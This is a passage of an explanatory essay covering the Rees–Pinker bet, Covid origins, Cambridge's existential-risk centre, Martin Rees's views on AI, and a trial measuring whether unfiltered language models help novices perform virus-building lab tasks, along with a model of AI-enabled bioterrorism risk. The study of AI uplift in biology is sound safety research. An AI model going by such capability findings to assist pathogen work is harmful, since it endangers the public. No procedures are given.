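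By the time Rees and Pinker published their essay that June, the laboratory theory had become more respectable. They cited the journalist Nicholas Wade, who had reported that the institute was altering viruses to make them more dangerous, that three of its workers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, and that nobody had found a plausible animal source. President Biden had asked the US intelligence agencies to report within 90 days. Rees and Pinker still thought the bet might never be settled, and they took some comfort in that, because proof of a leak could give an angry public a villain and turn people against science. Rees later told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan.

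Rees and Pinker needed a rule for settling the bet that did not depend on the scientific answer. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) wrote that they had borrowed the criterion and the deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus.

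The rule strongly favoured Pinker, because he would win if the agencies said nothing. According to Ridley, the American, European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He thought there was no chance of a statement from China's agency or the WHO, and Public Health England no longer existed. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, blamed bureaucratic inertia. A better reason for the agencies' silence is that they lacked the evidence to give odds.

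By then both men were leaning towards a lab leak, which would have made Rees right. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and that American scientists involved in the Wuhan experiments had a motive to play down that possibility. Pinker expected to win, but said he was uncertain and would "go with .6 for the lab leak". He wrote in his letter that Ridley and the biologist Alina Chan had made him think a leak more likely, while Peter Miller's arguments for an animal origin had made him think it less likely.

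The deadline passed without the statements, so Pinker won under the rule he and Rees had agreed on. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No", after 588 forecasters had together put the chance of "Yes" at 1%.

There is no published account of whether the charity has received the money. Long Bets probably collected the stakes in advance, although Ridley imagined Rees writing a cheque at the end of the year. According to Wired's *Wanna Bet* (2002), written when Long Bets opened, the foundation treats stakes as charitable donations from the moment the bet is made and holds the money until there is a result. If that still applied in 2017, Rees and Pinker had already paid, and the foundation only had to pass the money on.

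### Where the virus came from

A group of experts advising the WHO published its assessment of the virus's origin on 27 June 2025, six months after the deadline. The group had 27 members and had met 52 times. It considered four explanations: natural spread from animals, an accident in a laboratory or during field research, imported frozen food, and deliberate manipulation of the virus followed by an escape.

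The experts found no new evidence for the frozen food theory. They also found none that favoured deliberate manipulation, since the virus's unusual features could have arisen naturally. One of Ridley's main arguments concerns the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike protein that helps it infect human cells. The year before the outbreak, the Wuhan scientists had taken part in a plan to insert such a site into a virus of the same family. Ridley finds it suspicious that the first virus of that family known to have one then appeared in the same city. The coincidence is striking, but the plan doesn't prove that anyone carried out the experiment, and the WHO group noted that coronaviruses undergo the same kinds of mutation and recombination in nature.

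An animal origin has the most published evidence. The Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan played a significant part in the early spread, and genetic traces show that traders there sold several wild species that might have carried the virus. But the virus's closest known relatives, from bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. Nobody has traced the market's animals back through the farms and traders that supplied them. The group could not say when, where or how the first person caught the virus, including whether it happened at the market.

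The group could not properly assess the hypothesis of a laboratory accident because China did not provide the health records of laboratory staff in Wuhan or the documents on safety procedures that the WHO had requested. It concluded that it could neither rule out an accident nor prove one. Marietjie Venter, who chaired the group, was more dismissive in public than the written assessment was. The Independent quotes her as calling the hypothesis "very speculative, based on political opinions and not backed up by science".

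Not all the members agreed. Three, from institutes in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth resigned two weeks before publication. In 2026, 23 of the original 27 restated the main finding in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature: most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but it is not certain how the virus reached people.

The missing records make that finding weaker than it sounds. Scientists could collect viruses from bats and swabs from the market but could not inspect the laboratories' files, so they were bound to find more evidence for an animal origin than for a leak. China's secrecy is not proof of a leak either. In the news release accompanying the assessment, the WHO (2025) said that China had also failed to share hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan. Some of that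 information could strengthen the case for an animal origin.

American officials have since moved towards the view that the virus leaked from a laboratory, without settling the matter. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. According to Fortune (2025), the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence, had no new evidence, and still considered both explanations plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) argues for a leak outright. Neither would have helped Rees win the bet, because both came after the deadline and neither came from a public health agency. Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported that the release of the diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief, had revived the argument over the virus's origin. In November, Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*,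 described a dispute over whether the US government could release more of its intelligence. Kamb was writing for U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for disclosure.

### Winning the bet and being right

Pinker argued in his letter that a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence arrives, but that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. He wrote that his winning "does not resolve the scientific question". By his own numbers, there was a 60% chance of a leak and a 1% chance that two agencies would say so in time. Together, these imply at least a 59% chance that the virus came from a laboratory and Pinker would win anyway.

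If the virus came from animals, Rees's forecast for 2020 was wrong. But that would be only weak evidence about the danger he was describing, for the same reason that 23 years without a collapse are weak evidence about his 50% estimate.

A laboratory origin would raise other difficulties. The WHO group's definition of an accident includes a researcher catching a natural virus during fieldwork. This might fit Rees's idea of bioerror, but it would not involve an altered virus, and a health agency might not describe it as a laboratory leak. If the virus did escape from the Wuhan institute, Rees would have been right about the event but not necessarily about his reason for expecting it. The institute employed professional virologists with specialised equipment, so an accident there would show that a few expert laboratories can endanger the whole world, but not that millions of people can.

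## The Cambridge centre and later research

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They wanted to direct a small part of the university's talent and reputation to "the task of ensuring that our own species has a long-term future", according to CSER's *About us*. The centre traces its origins to Rees's warnings at the start of the century, not to the Reith Lectures.

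When the founders announced CSER that November, it had no premises and no long-term funding. Tallinn paid for the first lectures, workshops and grant applications, and a researcher on part-time loan from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute managed the centre. In May 2014, Rees was still describing its research programme as a plan. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement.

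The founders took on human extinction, a larger danger than most of those Rees had discussed in Cardiff. In *Existential Risks*, a 2014 paper for a conference of the Vatican's academies, Rees conceded that engineered pandemics and failing networks would not wipe everyone out and were "strictly speaking not 'existential'". He took his reason for studying extinction anyway from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it would be to kill all of humanity than 90% of it. Some people would say slightly worse, because the death toll is slightly higher, while others would say incomparably worse, because nobody would be born afterwards. Rees argued that anyone who takes the second view should want more work on extinction, even if the odds against it are a billion to one.

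Rees admitted in the same paper that such long odds are hard to defend. Designers of nuclear power stations have to convince regulators that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million a year. If a physics experiment threatened the whole Earth, the public might demand odds below one in a billion or even one in a trillion. But Rees said he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that the chance he was wrong was below one in a billion. This partly answers Park's complaint about invented probabilities, since experts can be mistaken about what is impossible, but it also makes the calculation of expected loss even less reliable. Rees wanted the new centre to compile a fuller register of existential risks and work out how to make society more resilient to the credible ones.

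### What CSER does

CSER's researchers work on biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*. The Cardiff lecture covered climate change, the misuse of biology and food, though food comes up in the centre's work for a different reason. In Feder's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), a Physics Today article, CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, points out that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages. She thinks that studying several threats together helps researchers find measures that protect against more than one.

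CSER does much of its research by bringing experts together. It has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects including the treaty that bans biological weapons. In 2017 its researchers asked some thirty European and American specialists to identify emerging issues in biological engineering, and then presented the resulting list of twenty to countries that belong to the treaty. This is a sensible way to study events that have never happened, but the results depend on the quality of the specialists' guesses.

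Other projects try to change what people in power do. Amadae told Feder that one researcher had developed a bond index to help big investors see where their money goes and avoid fossil fuels or AI if they wished. Other researchers have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. CSER staff have also joined military leaders in role-playing exercises meant to show how easily a decision can make conflict more likely. Amadae found it "eye-opening" how readily the participants agreed to buy more types of weapons.

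These projects fit Rees's argument in Cardiff that politics was more to blame than science for the lack of progress. A researcher inside a ministry can alert officials to a neglected danger, though the government will still face an election within a few years.

CSER's achievements are hard to measure because nobody can count the catastrophes it has prevented. CSER says workshops it helped organise at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change, but an encyclical has many sources. CSER's role in building up AI research is easier to see. In 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter from thousands of researchers supporting safe and beneficial AI. A year later it launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years. Both centres are now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity,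 which opened in 2023.

CSER began teaching in 2025, when it launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class of about thirty students, from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026. According to Feder, they are taking jobs in finance, the civil service and think tanks, and the first PhD students will arrive in autumn 2027. Only a handful of centres in the world study several existential risks at once, and Rees calls them "a small step".

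### Rees on artificial intelligence

AI was a minor subject for Rees in 2010, but it became one of CSER's main ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* lists runaway AI, engineered viruses and climate change as the problems the centre's founders wanted to tackle.

In his 2014 paper, Rees turned to AI only after discussing nuclear weapons, networks, biology and asteroids. He observed that computers still could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat, but he thought people might have to confront some ideas from science fiction, such as a supercomputer that let its controller dominate international finance, or a network that developed a mind of its own. He also repeated the mathematician I. J. Good's point from the 1960s that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need to make, because it could design its own successors.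 Rees hoped that machines would remain "idiot savants" but asked whether anyone could be confident that they would.

Rees discussed AI much more in *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, the published version of a lecture he gave at the University of Bath in February 2017. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built a program that beat the world champion at Go. The program had learned partly by playing against itself, and its designers didn't know how it reached its decisions. Rees expected machines to take over routine legal work, medical diagnosis and surgery, and thought society would need to redistribute a great deal of wealth as a result. He left open whether a machine with a mind of its own would stay docile. Some experts already wanted guidelines, while others were more worried about human stupidity than about AI.

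At Bath he still expected the biological threats to come first, with bioerror and bioterror a concern within 10 or 15 years and human-level AI perhaps decades or centuries away. By 2026, some of the AI he had predicted was, in his account, part of ordinary life. On 4 June, in a House of Lords debate on a bill to regulate AI, he welcomed machines that "supplement, if not replace" white-collar jobs, legal work, accountancy and surgery, and said that this clearly needed national regulation (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). He then urged peers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to larger changes, a phrase he had also used in 2014 and 2017.

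Rees has been bolder about the distant future. He told the New Statesman (2022) that humans are likely to "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities" this century. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, he treated humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that would build successors of their own. According to the host's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse and powerful future, rather than to lose our species. The condition in the episode's title is important because a future full of machines without an inner life would presumably be a poor exchange. At Bath, Rees had mentioned that philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have one.

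Rees was "very skeptical" about AI takeover scenarios in an interview for the podcast Keen On America, recorded after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize in 2024. He worried more about people's dependence on worldwide networks, and thought society could collapse within two or three days if those networks failed. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, he grouped AI with biotechnology and cyber technology as tools that let a few people cause a catastrophe. An interviewer on a podcast that CSER features asked him why he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks, but that seems to overstate his position.

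In the summer of 2026, Feder asked Rees for his worst nightmare, and Rees again chose an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of electricity and the internet. He added that advances in AI and biotechnology were making such threats more serious. So although Rees talks about AI much more than he did in 2010, biology is still his main fear.

### A trial with novices

Rees also told Feder that "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen". Some experts already can. His larger claim, that millions of people will be able to, depends on how quickly the skill spreads. AI could speed up that spread by teaching people who have no access to a human expert.

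Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

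On the main test, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. AI also made no significant difference to any single task in the full sample. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

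AI did seem to help people make progress. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models often gave wrong answers, and the AI group's trust in them fell over the eight weeks.

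The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Nine of the 153 participants, about 6%, completed the core tasks with no human teacher. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project, so the result doesn't mean that 6% of novices could make a virus. A person working alone at home would find it much harder.

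The trial excluded skilled people, so it provides no evidence about them. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, which may be why other studies have found that AI helps trained researchers. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before it ended. The researchers warn against using their findings to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

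### From test results to risk

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only skill. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to work out how a change in skill would affect the risk of an attack. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote the report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy.

He considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only attacks that start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000 people. The calculation is a more careful version of the earlier example of a million capable people:

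yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ capable people × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic

To estimate the number of capable people, Righetti starts with three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. He then estimates how many in each group could make a virus without being stopped. He also estimates how many people an epidemic might kill, which gives him the expected loss. He draws the numbers from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

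Righetti compares the present risk with the risk in a future where AI can both enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and help people produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The table gives his middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. He assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards.

| | Baseline | If AI passes both tests |
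|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

If those yearly chances stayed constant, the risk over twenty years would be 3% at the baseline and 18% with the help of AI.

These figures partly support both Rees and Pinker. With AI, there are nearly a million capable people, and the top of the range is nearly five million. But hardly any of them would do harm. Righetti's middle estimates imply that each capable person has roughly a one in 90 million chance of starting an epidemic in a given year, much lower than the one in ten million in the earlier example. Even so, Righetti values the extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year.

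Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their middle estimates were similar but lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Because they gave these figures while reviewing Righetti's work, their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

The middle estimates probably understate the expected loss. Righetti's range for deaths with AI help extends about 290,000 above the middle figure of 14,000 but less than 13,000 below it, so the average over the whole range would be considerably higher. The average is the relevant figure for anyone who weighs disasters by expected loss, as Rees does, but it depends heavily on the most extreme and least certain possibilities.

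The trial gave no sign that the models of mid-2025 had passed the first of Righetti's two tests, since the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks. But it couldn't quite rule this out. At the top of the trial's margin of error for those tasks, AI would have made success 2.6 times as likely. That would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate by just over ten percentage points, to about 17%, although the tasks were easier than making an influenza virus. The trial did not cover attack planning.

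Righetti's estimates describe what would follow if AI reached a certain level, so they don't go out of date with each new model as the trial's do. Someone still has to test whether AI has reached that level. He also covers skilled people, but relies mostly on judgement to do so. He assumes that a fifth of those with doctorates in laboratory biology could already make a virus, and that AI would double that share. In a worse scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, and expected deaths rise to 50,000 a year.

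No lone attacker has ever started an epidemic, so the baseline of 0.15% can't be checked against past cases. As with Rees's fifty-fifty odds, a few decades without a disaster would provide little evidence of whether the estimate is right. Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models of other dangers, including nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, have reached very different conclusions. He leaves out states, larger groups and pathogens that don't spread from person to person, and thinks his figures should be treated as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. He counts only deliberate attacks, so the figures also exclude bioerror.
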